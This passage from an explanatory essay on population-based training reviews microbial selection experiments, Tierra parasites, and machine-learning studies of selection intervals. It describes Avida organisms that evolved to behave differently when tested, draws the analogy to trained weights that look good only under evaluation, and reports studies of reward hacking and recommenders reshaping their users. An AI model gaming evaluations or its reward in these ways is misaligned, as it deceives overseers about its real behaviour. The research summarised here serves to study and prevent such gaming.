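Grazing was a problem as well as free-riding. *Cafeteria*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria, rose from 2% to 76% of the eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) over the same four days. Wright and colleagues think this grazing explains why activity and total biomass had dropped by day 4.

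In a second experiment, the researchers measured activity every day and transferred the cultures just after it peaked. Within seven transfers, activity reached almost 90 micromolar per day, about 100 times the best result of the first experiment. They also switched to smaller cultures, constant shaking, a different growth medium and a higher temperature. A randomly selected control stayed at about 0.08 under the new conditions, so these changes alone do not explain the gain. But the researchers did not run a selected line with a fixed transfer schedule under the same conditions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better timing.

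### Too short and too long

The chitin cultures are a reason to keep rounds short, but Xie, Yuan and Shou (2019) found in *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success* that rounds can be too short.

The simulated community has two species. Helpers digest waste and release a by-product that Manufacturers need in order to grow. Manufacturers divert part of their potential growth to making a product that the experimenter wants. The product benefits the cells only because communities that make more of it are more likely to be chosen. A Manufacturer that makes none grows faster and still benefits when its community is chosen.

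Each round had 100 communities, each starting with a total biomass of about 100 units (50 to 100 cells) and growing for about six doublings. When Xie and colleagues chose communities at random, production fell to zero as nonproducers took over. When they bred from the top one or two communities, production stopped falling but barely improved. The best investment for the community was 41% of a Manufacturer's potential growth, but the Manufacturers stayed far below that.

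Luck distorted the selection, because a pipette that should deliver 100 cells may deliver anywhere from 70 to 130, and a community that starts with more cells makes more product by the deadline. In one round that Xie and colleagues examined closely, the winning community's Manufacturers put less into making product than those in the median community. The next generation inherited this lower effort but not the lucky start.

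Production rose almost to its maximum when Xie and colleagues gave every newborn community the same biomass of each species. It also rose when they lengthened the round from 17 to 20 time units. By then the communities had nearly used up their food, so those with an unlucky start had time to catch up. Breeding equally from the top 10% also helped somewhat, because it kept good communities that had started poorly. But when they removed the luck by fixing the starting biomass, breeding from only the very best worked better.

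But when rounds lasted for many more doublings, or newborn communities were much larger, nonproducers took over every community and left no good one to choose. The best round length therefore depends on whether noise or free-riding does more damage, and a modest extension can help even when free-riders are present.

Two other results in the simulations are closer to reward gaming. If the experimenter dilutes each winning community by a fixed factor instead of to a fixed biomass, selection favours larger and larger newborn communities, because starting larger is an easy way to raise total production. If the score is product per unit of Manufacturer biomass, selection keeps raising investment until Manufacturers grow too slowly to survive.

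### Mixtures that selection cannot reach

The starting point matters a lot in Lee and colleagues' model, in which the group closest to a target mix of fast-growing and slow-growing cells founds the next ten groups. Slow cells grow at a rate of 0.5 and fast cells at 0.53, and slow cells mutate into fast ones at a rate of 0.0001. The fast cells could represent bacteria that have lost an engineered function that slowed their growth. Each group starts with 1,000 cells and grows for about 4.8 time units per round. Lee and colleagues counted a target as reached if the average result over many runs was within five percentage points of it.

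| Target share of fast cells | Starting share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Any | Reaches the target |
| 50% | Any | Settles near 70% |
| 10% | Low | Reaches the target |
| 10% | 45% or 95% | Settles near 70% |

A population selected for a target of 10% fast cells can therefore fail permanently if their share drifts too high. Choosing the best group removes more fast cells than growth adds only while the share is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, the share rises to about 70%, where fewer slow cells are left to displace and growth and selection balance again. With three types of cell, a population may start close enough to its target in principle, but pass through a mixture where growth is too strong and never get back.

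Longer maturation narrows the range of targets selection can reach. The 4.8 time units are close to the minimum, since a group needs roughly that long to produce enough cells for ten new groups. Selecting among more groups helps only a little. By Lee and colleagues' formula, going from 10 groups to 100 moves the typical winner from about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations from the average. But one parent must then found 100 groups, which takes about 9.2 time units and gives the fast cells nearly twice as long to spread.

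Smaller newborn groups, which vary more by chance, help much more. With 700 cells or fewer, every target became reachable. However, the model leaves out measurement error and limits on food. Chance variation is useful when it produces inherited differences between groups, but Xie and colleagues found that it can mislead the experimenter when the score depends on it, because some groups then score well by luck.

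### Selection between groups in the laboratory

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler tested how this variation can help cooperators in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (2009). They engineered two strains of *E. coli*, only one of which produced a signalling molecule that switched on an antibiotic-resistance gene in both. When grown with the antibiotic, nonproducers outgrew producers within each mixed group, but the producers' overall share could still rise because groups with more producers grew more. Starting each group from very few cells was enough to create the necessary differences between groups.

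This is good evidence that selection between groups can outweigh free-riding within them, in a system built for the purpose. Experiments on more complex communities have been less successful. *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection* (Yu, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) combined 13 experiments that compared selected communities with randomly selected ones. On average the selected communities did about 28% better, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% worse to 76% better. In one experiment, on the breakdown of an antifungal drug, the selected communities improved about ninefold over the control. Without that experiment, the average gain is 9% and still not quite statistically significant.

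Selection worked better in experiments with more communities, and in those that kept the chosen communities separate instead of pooling them. Both results fit the theory, although 13 experiments is a small sample for comparing four design features at once. Yu and colleagues also expected more frequent selection to work better, but they could not test this because the publications gave the time between rounds in days rather than microbial generations. The only chitin result they included was the nine-day line's 4% gain, so the average may understate what well-timed selection can do.

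In *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities*, Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues (2024) tried to deal with both pooling and growth within communities. They assembled 29 communities of four species each, chosen from 11 species. After four days of growth, they separated the species in the ten best communities and built 29 new communities that resembled the winners, most with one species swapped for another. The four species started each round in roughly equal numbers, so a fast grower could not carry its lead into the next round.

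After 18 rounds, the five best communities broke down 73% of an industrial pollutant, compared with 62% at the start and 63% in a randomly selected control. The best community still contained a free-rider, a species that did not improve degradation and sometimes appeared to reduce it. Selection on whole groups can preserve a free-rider if the other species perform well enough, and in this case the experimenters copied it along with the rest of the community.

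### Generations and learning within a round

In PBT, agents do not reproduce between selection steps. If a team in the parcel depot starts an interval with one free-rider, no copy of that agent can appear until the next copying step. A longer interval therefore does not spread free-riders the way longer maturation spreads fast-growing cells.

The agents keep learning during that time, whereas microbes have nothing like gradient training. If each agent's training reward counts only its own deliveries, every clearer on the team may learn to stop clearing. This could happen faster than any takeover by growth because all the agents can change at once, without inheriting anything from one another. If the training reward is the team's total, learning may instead push them toward clearing. The microbial experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

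The problem of noisy scores carries over to PBT more directly, since it does not depend on how the members reproduce. An agent that happens to get easy episodes will score well, but copies with the same weights won't necessarily do so. Longer evaluation would help for the same reason that a somewhat longer round helped in the work of Xie and colleagues. PBT often copies at random from the top 20%, which is also closer to their less strict selection rule than to breeding only from the winner.

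The moving peak in the chitin cultures may also have a counterpart in agent training. If agents get faster at a task that runs out, such as clearing a fixed stock of parcels, a score taken late may record mostly idle time. This problem does not arise if the task restarts every episode or the score counts everything delivered since the start.

### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer built by the biologist Thomas Ray. Its memory, called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Each program receives regular slices of processor time, and random copying errors create variants. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper deletes programs to make room, usually starting with those that are old or make many errors. A program's fitness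 is its success at leaving descendants, since no experimenter scores programs or picks winners.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. The original program calculates its length by searching for patterns that mark its beginning and end. A single flipped bit can turn the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those instructions, so its offspring have no copying routine.

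These offspring can still reproduce because Tierra lets programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it. A parasite that lies close enough to a complete program uses that program's copying routine to copy itself. In his note *parasites* (1996), Ray reports that parasites could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had about half as much code to copy. The host loses nothing directly, but it must now compete for space with a program that replicates faster.

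As parasites become common, more of them end up too far from a host to copy themselves. Their failed attempts count as errors, which move them up the reaper's list. The parasites die off, the hosts recover, and the cycle begins again. This frequency dependence prevents this kind of parasite from taking over completely, because it cannot reproduce without hosts.

Hosts also evolved defences. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite, which died out quickly when surrounded by them. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance and coexisted with the resistant hosts in a stable cycle. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length, and none could invade.

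Hyper-parasites had a more drastic defence, which was to exploit the parasites in turn. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. The parasite's processor time then goes into copying the hyper-parasite. Unlike ordinary parasites, hyper-parasites can also reproduce alone, so they could drive the parasites extinct and dominate the soup.

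Their success left a population of closely related programs, in which social forms evolved. One of these was 61 instructions long, 24% shorter than the original program, but it could reproduce only when it lay next to a similar program. It sent control to a point at the end of its neighbour, from which control returned to its own beginning. Cheaters of only 27 instructions then evolved that could sit between two social programs and intercept control. They inserted their own location and length, so that the next social program's code copied them.

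None of these types took over permanently in the runs Ray describes. Hyper-parasites came closest, but social forms replaced them and cheaters then invaded the social forms. Parasites even helped preserve variety. When Ray started a soup with 20 sizes of self-sufficient program and turned mutation off, eight sizes were left after 30 million instructions. When he added one kind of parasite, 16 were left, including the parasite. Two communities died out in long runs, but Ray suspects that their programs had grown too long to copy reliably at the existing mutation rate.

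PBT can't be expected to show the same self-limiting cycles. A Tierran parasite needs a working host to be copied, but in PBT an outside program does the copying, no matter how few contributors remain. A PBT designer can, however, change the score when free-riders appear, which isn't possible in Tierra because it has no score.

### The test that organisms passed by not replicating

Avida is a later system of self-copying programs, in which organisms can earn extra processor time by performing computational tasks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes one about Avida. Charles Ofria, one of the system's developers, wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations without their also evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he had the system measure the mutant's replication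 rate in a separate test environment and delete the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The test recorded no replication, so they passed. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they replicated quickly. The organisms did not need to understand the test. Deleting every mutant that replicated quickly on the test inputs meant that the only fast replicators left were those that were fast only on other inputs.

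Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Replication rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. A mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of appearing slow during the test, and mutants that passed could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and removing any organism that was about to outcompete its ancestors.

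The story includes no measurements of how often or how quickly this happened, but the mechanism requires only heritable differences in behaviour and a test that the organisms can distinguish from the conditions in which they reproduce. PBT with a separate evaluation can meet both requirements. Weights that produce good behaviour only during evaluation would be copied as often as weights that always produce it. Jaderberg and colleagues scored their reinforcement-learning agents on recent training episodes, so there was no separate test for the agents to recognise, but any flaw in the training reward would also affect selection.

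## Experiments on whether adding selection makes agents game the task

Krueger and colleagues tested whether selection itself makes agents game a task. They trained the same learners with and without PBT, on tasks simple enough to work through by hand. In each task, agents could raise their score in a way that the learner's own training ignored, and they checked whether adding PBT made agents do so.

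### A game against the agent's own past

The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, regardless of the agent's previous action, but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that defects with a fixed probability p therefore averages −p/2 per step, which ranges from 0 if it always cooperates to −1/2 if it always defects.

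Krueger and colleagues wanted an agent that considers only its present reward, because such an agent has no incentive to change its surroundings so that later rewards come more easily. The news recommender changes its surroundings in this way when it drives away unpredictable users. Cooperation stands in for that behaviour in the test, because the agent gives up some reward now to make the next step easier. Defecting is therefore the intended behaviour, and an agent fails if it cooperates more often than it defects.

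Cooperation in this test is only partly comparable to gaming, because the scorer has no bug to exploit and cooperation is harmless in itself. Agents also don't have to discover how to cooperate, since they already do so about half the time on average at the start. The test can therefore show whether selection preserves and spreads an unwanted behaviour that is already common, but not how often a population would discover a rare exploit.

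Each agent had one adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. The agents learned by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, which Krueger and colleagues set to ignore all future rewards. PBT then ranked the agents, in populations of 10, 100 or 1,000, by their reward on the last step of each interval.

Without PBT, the agents learned to defect and passed the test. With PBT, they often failed, and failures were more common with larger populations and shorter PBT intervals. Krueger and colleagues had expected both effects. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for PBT to copy. With the random starting values in these experiments, the most cooperative of 10 agents typically begins by cooperating about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96%.

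Shorter intervals give PBT more chances to influence the population and leave less time for training to turn a cooperator into a defector before PBT copies it. The learning rates started anywhere between 0.01 and 1, so some agents learned to defect far more slowly than others. PBT copies learning rates as well as weights, so selection for cooperation could also have favoured slow learners.

A second test used prediction instead of rewards. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying on the next step and became easy to predict. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but reduces the error on the next. The learner again passed with ordinary training, while training with PBT could lead to high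 levels of failure.

### Two ways selection can reward cooperation

PBT favoured cooperation, which brings its benefit later, even though it ranked agents on a single step's reward. With an interval of two or more steps, the agent's own earlier action affects the reward on the scoring step. A constant cooperator then scores 0 and a constant defector −1/2, so selection takes the result of earlier cooperation into account even though training does not.

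This explanation doesn't work when the interval is one step, yet PBT still produced cooperation in that case. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favored cooperation because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, which raises its current reward.

Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents that always cooperate and score 0. One agent switches to defecting and scores 1/2, so PBT copies it over one of the others. On the next step, the new defector scores 1/2 because the previous action in its environment was cooperation. The original defector now scores −1/2, and PBT overwrites it with a copy of the new one. Krueger and colleagues say that the cycle then repeats. But by their payoff table, both defectors score −1/2 on the following step, below the three cooperators, so PBT begins to replace them with cooperators. Defection outscores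 cooperation only on the first step after cooperation, so it never spreads beyond two agents.

The example shows how one-step selection can preserve cooperation, but starting cooperation is harder. In a population of constant defectors, a new cooperator scores −1 on its first step, the lowest score in the population, and PBT immediately overwrites it. If PBT selected every two steps instead, the cooperator's score would reach 0 before selection and it would rank first. One-step selection therefore depends on having cooperators in the initial population.

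Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. To isolate the longer horizon, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than one, as expected if the outer loop works by taking later rewards into account. A longer horizon can therefore have this effect without copying and replacement.

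To isolate the correlation, the researchers removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If the previous action were equally likely to be defecting or cooperating, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent tends to repeat its actions, so much of its experience of each action comes after taking that same action. This can bring the two estimates closer together.

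In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. In the rest it learned to defect. The agent was given a contrived start, in which it received one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and began as if it had just cooperated. Without that kind of start, it always learned to defect. The control shows that correlation alone can produce cooperation, but not that it does so easily. Neither control measures how much each mechanism contributed to the PBT results.

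### Rotating agents through environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates still gives up immediate reward, but the benefit now goes to whichever learner enters its environment next.

This turns cooperation into a public good. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns x − 1 on average and a defector earns x − 1/2. Defectors always earn 1/2 more, so selection favours them even though everyone would do better if all cooperated. Free-riding was the problem in the parcel depot, but here it removes the behaviour that the designer doesn't want.

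The number of learners must be larger than the selection interval. Otherwise a learner can return to an environment it improved and collect the benefit before PBT scores it. The environment copies also must not influence one another.

Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without PBT. It also kept the Q-learning agents from cooperating more than half the time, the threshold for failure, in any run. Cooperation stayed higher mainly in small populations with short intervals between selections. With 10 learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

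Krueger and colleagues do not explain this exception, but chance is a plausible cause. With 10 learners, each round of PBT replaces two agents based on one noisy reward. Within a few rounds, the whole population could descend from one agent that happened to be fairly cooperative, leaving little variation for selection to act on.

Swapping also has a drawback, because it removes the incentive for useful investments as well as harmful ones. If an agent in the depot repaired the conveyor belt for its own later use, it would lose the reward for doing so.

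### A simulated news service

To test whether PBT would have the same effect in a more complex task than the first two, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article the user will click on and puts a type in the top position. The user's loyalty then changes in proportion to their interest in the top article, and loyal types visit more often. Seeing a type of article at the top also makes that type of user more interested in it.

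A recommender can raise its accuracy by learning what users like, by attracting more users of a type it predicts well, or by making users' interests more predictable. Krueger and colleagues built their simulation so that the audience changes somewhat under any recommender, and they wanted to know whether PBT would increase that change.

They trained 20 recommenders at a time with a selection interval of 10 steps. They ran 20 trials, each paired with a trial without PBT with the same random seed. PBT ranked the recommenders by accuracy and copied only their weights, with no changes to their settings. Any effect therefore came from selecting weights, not from finding better learning rates.

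With PBT, accuracy rose faster, and the audience and its interests also changed faster. Users' interests changed more overall, too. In a typical run, one type of user made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

Faster learning could explain some of this, since a recommender that improves sooner also affects its users sooner. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared runs at the same level of accuracy. PBT was associated with more change in the audience and its interests than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, but with less when accuracy was low. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive. That is plausible, but accuracy isn't an independent measure of skill here, because a changed audience is easier to predict. Runs with equal accuracy may differ in how much the recommender learned and how predictable its users happened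 to become.

The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings. It held when the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that PBT can amplify a feedback effect, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real news service.

Context swapping did not work in this simulation. It made little difference to the changes under PBT, and it slowed learning without PBT. With 20 learners and an interval of 10, no learner could return to the same audience before selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method failed because the audiences diverged. A recommender that suits one audience may do badly with the next, whereas every copy of the prisoner's dilemma has the same rules. This is a serious limitation, because copies of an environment will diverge when agents can reshape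 it.

### Evolution strategies and reward hacking

A more recent experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a population method and report in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that it was less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning.

Their method, called evolution strategies (ES), differs from PBT in what happens to the population. ES keeps one central model with weights θ. In each round it makes N copies, adds random noise εₙ to each copy's weights, and scores them. It then moves the central model by

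α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙεₙ

where α is the learning rate and Rₙ is copy n's reward, rescaled so that the rewards in each round average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The central model moves towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly, and ES throws the copies away.

If one of 30 copies finds an exploit and the others all get the same lower score, the exploiter's rescaled reward is √29, or about 5.4, however large its lead was. With Qiu and colleagues' settings, this moves the central model about 9% of the way towards the exploiter, whereas PBT would copy the exploiter whole. ES also has no takeover in the sense used for PBT, because no copy survives the round to leave descendants.

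Qiu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give concise answers, using either ES or the reinforcement-learning method GRPO. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of a short correct answer. If the correct answer was "8", any single character would receive the full reward. Some GRPO runs included a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, measured by KL divergence, which increases as the model's output probabilities move further from the original ones.

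| Method | KL penalty | Mean reward | Mean KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Observed |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Observed |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | Not observed |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | Not observed |
| ES, less noise | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | Not observed |
| ES, more noise | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | Not observed |

The averages leave out the models that hacked the reward. These models produced short strings of meaningless symbols instead of words. ES never did this, even without a penalty to discourage it.

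The experiment used only two training prompts, eight test prompts and four runs per setting. Qiu and colleagues say that GRPO "sometimes" hacked the reward but give no rate. A small penalty prevented this, and GRPO then earned almost the same reward as the best ES setting, though it moved further from the original model. The result is therefore better evidence against using GRPO with little or no penalty than against reinforcement learning in general.

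Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, GRPO explores by choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, which gives it many chances to hit on a symbol that exploits the reward. ES instead changes the weights at random, and each copy then answers without further randomness. Second, ES favours weights whose neighbours score well on average, and they argue that a hacked solution usually has few good neighbours. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for their broader idea that ES smooths out an uneven reward.

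Commenters on the forum LessWrong questioned this reasoning in a discussion titled *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*. With very little noise, ES estimates how to increase expected reward, as reinforcement learning does, so the two should be similarly prone to hacking. With more noise, ES favours solutions that survive small changes to the weights, but one commenter saw no general reason why hacks should be more fragile than honest solutions. Another suggested testing the explanation directly by measuring the reward of models close to a hacked one. The post says that ES produced a couple of hacked answers, whereas Qiu and colleagues report none.

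An older experiment shows that ES can settle on an exploit. *Back to Basics* (2018) used a form of ES to train networks to play Atari games, and one network learned to exploit a bug in *Qbert*. ES found and kept this exploit even though 22 of 30 test games with the same network ended in a low score. Whether the exploit worked depended on the game's starting conditions, which is a different kind of fragility from sensitivity to small changes in the weights.

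*Evolution Strategies at Scale* appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026 with the claim about reward hacking still in its abstract. Follow-up work that year tested other parts of the paper. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the original ES code on two smaller models and found that GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. They then trained one of the models on arithmetic puzzles. With ES, its score on an unrelated common-sense test kept falling after its puzzle performance had stopped improving, and ended about 10% below its best, while with GRPO the common-sense score stayed stable.

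Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that ES matched or beat GRPO on four tasks. But when they trained one model on the tasks in sequence, ES changed the model's behaviour on tasks it wasn't being trained on more than GRPO did. Training on mathematics produced a KL divergence of 0.62 on chemistry questions with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. They attribute this to the many directions in which a model's weights can move without affecting the reward. The scores contain no useful information about these directions, so ES drifts along them at random. Under their theory, the squared size of this drift grows with the number of training steps and shrinks with population size.

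Neither study tested reward hacking, so the original claim still lacks an independent check. But both give reason to doubt that ES generally keeps a model closer to its original behaviour, as the conciseness experiment suggested. A model trained with ES could avoid exploiting the reward and still lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

Evolution can also work on written strategies instead of weights. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with this kind of evolutionary search, using the same reward function for both. The search uses a language model to combine two strategies and alter the result, and keeps the highest scorers. This method is closer to PBT than ES is, because a successful variant survives intact and can become a parent. It therefore lacks any protection ES may get from averaging over many noisy copies.

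## How the selection interval changes which agents win

Krueger and colleagues saw more unwanted behaviour when PBT selected more often. The selection interval also affects which agents win when none of them is gaming the system. PBT copies the agents that are ahead at selection, so it may overwrite one that would have finished first. Researchers call this preference for quick gains "greediness".

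Suppose two agents both score 100. One lowers its learning rate, gains 40 points at once and then improves by 1 point per million training steps. The other keeps its higher rate and improves by 3 points per million. After t million steps, their scores are

140 + t and 100 + 3t

so the second agent takes the lead after 20 million steps. If PBT selects every 50 million steps, the second agent leads by 250 to 190 at the first selection. If PBT selects every million steps, the second agent is behind at each of the first 19 selections. Under the 25% rule, copies of the first agent can fill a population of 32 in six rounds. The agent with better prospects then disappears at least 14 million steps before it would have taken the lead.

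### Two kinds of collapse

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, by Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, studies the selection interval and describes two ways that selecting too often can ruin a long training run.

One effect of short selection intervals is that settings collapse, and the learning rate is the clearest example. An agent with a high rate keeps overshooting the best weights nearby. Lowering the rate lets it settle and raises its score almost immediately, but smaller changes also make it harder to leave for a better solution elsewhere. In these experiments, PBT multiplied each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.25. If the agent with the lower rate wins every time, the rate falls to 11% of its starting value in ten rounds. With a round every million steps, that takes 1% of a billion-step run. An agent that raises its rate again usually loses points before it can find anything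 better, and the next selection removes it.

Doulazmi and colleagues show one such run on Humanoid, a task in which a simulated body learns to run. PBT stopped improving after 340 million steps. Humanoid has strong local optima, such as running on one leg, that beat all similar solutions but are not the best overall. An agent that starts using its other leg scores much worse at first, so a population that selects every million steps has trouble getting past that stage.

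The other is a collapse of diversity, which comes from copying weights and can happen even if the settings never change. Jaderberg and colleagues pointed out that founding lineages can only disappear, and the interval determines how soon this happens. In a population of 32 equally good agents ranked purely by chance, where each round copies each of the top eight once over the bottom eight, roughly six founding lineages remain after 20 rounds and typically only one after about 120. With a round every million steps, the population typically reaches a single lineage after about 120 million steps, whereas a billion-step run with a round every 50 million steps has only 20 rounds and ends with several lineages.

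To separate the two collapses, Doulazmi and colleagues ran PBT with every agent on the same default settings, so that selection could copy only weights, and compared it with 32 agents trained independently. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying weights helped, but PBT did worse when it could also tune settings. The collapse of settings therefore seems to have caused the drop on those tasks. On other tasks, PBT could fall behind the independent agents even with fixed settings, which suggests that lost diversity was the cause.

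Enlarging the population did not reliably solve either problem. On Humanoid, PBT did worse with 64 agents than with 32, perhaps because a larger population finds a good local optimum sooner and then converges on it. Going from 32 to 80 agents helped a lot on Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, but not enough on Walker2D. Doulazmi and colleagues also tried storing the 16 best agents so far and returning them to the population every 50 rounds. This helped on Hopper, where PBT sometimes lost skills it had learned. On Humanoid, the stored agents soon all belonged to the same local optimum.

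### Selecting every million steps

The main comparison used five movement tasks from Brax, a physics simulator. Each method trained 32 agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The methods could vary the learning rate and the entropy cost, which controls how strongly training encourages random actions. PBT selected agents every million steps. The control, random search, gave each agent random settings at the start and never changed them or copied anything between agents. An agent's fitness was its average reward over 512 episodes.

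The table gives the best agent's score, averaged over the middle half of seven runs. The last column shows results for Doulazmi and colleagues' multiple-interval method.

| Task | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 50 million | PBT, 1 billion | Random search, 1 billion | Multiple intervals, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 8,348 | 9,021 | 16,171 | 17,713 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,542 | 2,437 | 2,519 | 2,498 | 2,819 |
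| Ant | 6,820 | 6,858 | 7,900 | 9,050 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,914 | 4,906 | 5,143 | 5,503 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,822 | 3,309 | 3,870 | 7,005 | 9,545 |

After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of random search or about level with it on every task except Humanoid. After a billion, it was behind on four of the five. In the most extreme case, Walker2D, PBT led at 50 million steps but gained only 48 points from 20 times as much training, while random search more than doubled its score. By then, the PBT population was also doing worse than a single agent with the default settings, which scored 4,261.

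This is strong evidence against selecting every million steps in a run of that length, but not against selection itself. Doulazmi and colleagues took that interval from earlier work. When they tried PBT with intervals of 10, 25 and 50 million steps, most of these slower versions beat random search. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah.

### Combining several intervals

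The multiple-interval method divides the 32 agents into four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. Frequent selection exploits quick gains, while infrequent selection gives agents time to show their longer-term performance.

When a group reaches its selection step, it ranks its eight agents:

1. The best two stay and supply copies.
2. The third and fourth continue training unchanged.
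3. The fifth and sixth may give way to better agents from other groups.
4. The worst two become copies of the best two, with altered settings.

If the better agent comes from a slower group, the fifth and sixth agents copy both its weights and its settings. A slow group that is ahead suggests that the fast group is stuck, so the fast group restarts from the better solution. If the better agent comes from a faster group, they copy only its weights and take their settings from the best agent in their own group. The fast agent may have got ahead by cutting its learning rate too early, and copying that rate would spread the same problem to the slow group.

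This method had the highest score on all five tasks at both horizons. Versions that always copied settings along with weights, or that had no exchange between groups, did worse. Doulazmi and colleagues also traced the ancestry of the best Humanoid agent after three billion steps. Early in the run, the lineage's learning rate rose briefly and then fell under fast selection. Slow groups then lowered the rate gradually, and fast groups made the final sharp cuts. Greedy selection helped at the end, when a slower strategy had little time left to produce gains.

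*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) describes an earlier method that tries to predict which agents will do well later. This method also divides the population into groups. One group uses ordinary PBT, while the others favour settings under which scores rise fastest. The method measures this rate by training extra agents, called evaluators, with the settings in question. It beat ordinary PBT on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark.

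Doulazmi and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that faster improvement now means a better result later, and prefer to let some agents train for longer before judging them. They did not test their method against the earlier one, which has no public code and whose ImageNet experiment would have taken 200 days of computing on a specialised chip.

Four groups are impractical with only eight agents. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) keeps one small population and lengthens its selection interval during the run. The method starts with frequent selection and restarts with a longer interval when progress stalls. In one example, the interval went from 1% of the training budget to 2% and then 4%. At each restart, half the agents get new random weights, and the rest keep a shrunken version of their old weights with noise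 added. This restores some of the diversity that copying removed. Across eight tasks, the method on average matched or beat five earlier versions of PBT without more training.

### When a shorter interval helps

A test at much shorter intervals gave mixed results, so the results on Brax don't show that longer intervals are always better. Bai and Cheng (2024), in *Generalized Population-Based Training for Hyperparameter Optimization in Reinforcement Learning*, cut the interval from 50,000 steps to 10,000 on six control tasks, with populations of four and eight agents. Ordinary PBT's reported score rose in eight of the 12 cases and fell in four, though two of the increases were tiny.

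With four agents, changing the selection interval raised the score on a swimming task from 134 to 157 but lowered the score on Ant from 5,347 to 4,051. With eight agents, the same change lowered the swimming score from 157 to 132, so the direction of its effect on that task depended on population size.

The scores in this comparison appear to be the best of seven runs. This makes the increases harder to interpret, because greater variation between runs tends to raise the best score even if the average stays the same. Bai and Cheng found that results varied more from run to run at the shorter interval and that training became more erratic. They attribute the instability to less accurate scores, since agents have less time to show how good they are before PBT compares them.

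A less greedy version of PBT pairs agents at random. In each pair, the worse agent copies the better agent's weights and moves its own settings towards the better agent's. An agent that develops slowly therefore keeps its weights until it is paired with a better one. This version beat ordinary PBT or came within 1% of it in 11 of the 12 cases at the shorter interval.

Greediness can help, because an agent that improves quickly may also end up best. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) compared five versions of PBT. The versions that use a statistical model to choose new settings tended to be greedier. They did better when short-term gains also helped in the long run and worse when they did not. No version was best in both situations.

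### The limit of very long intervals

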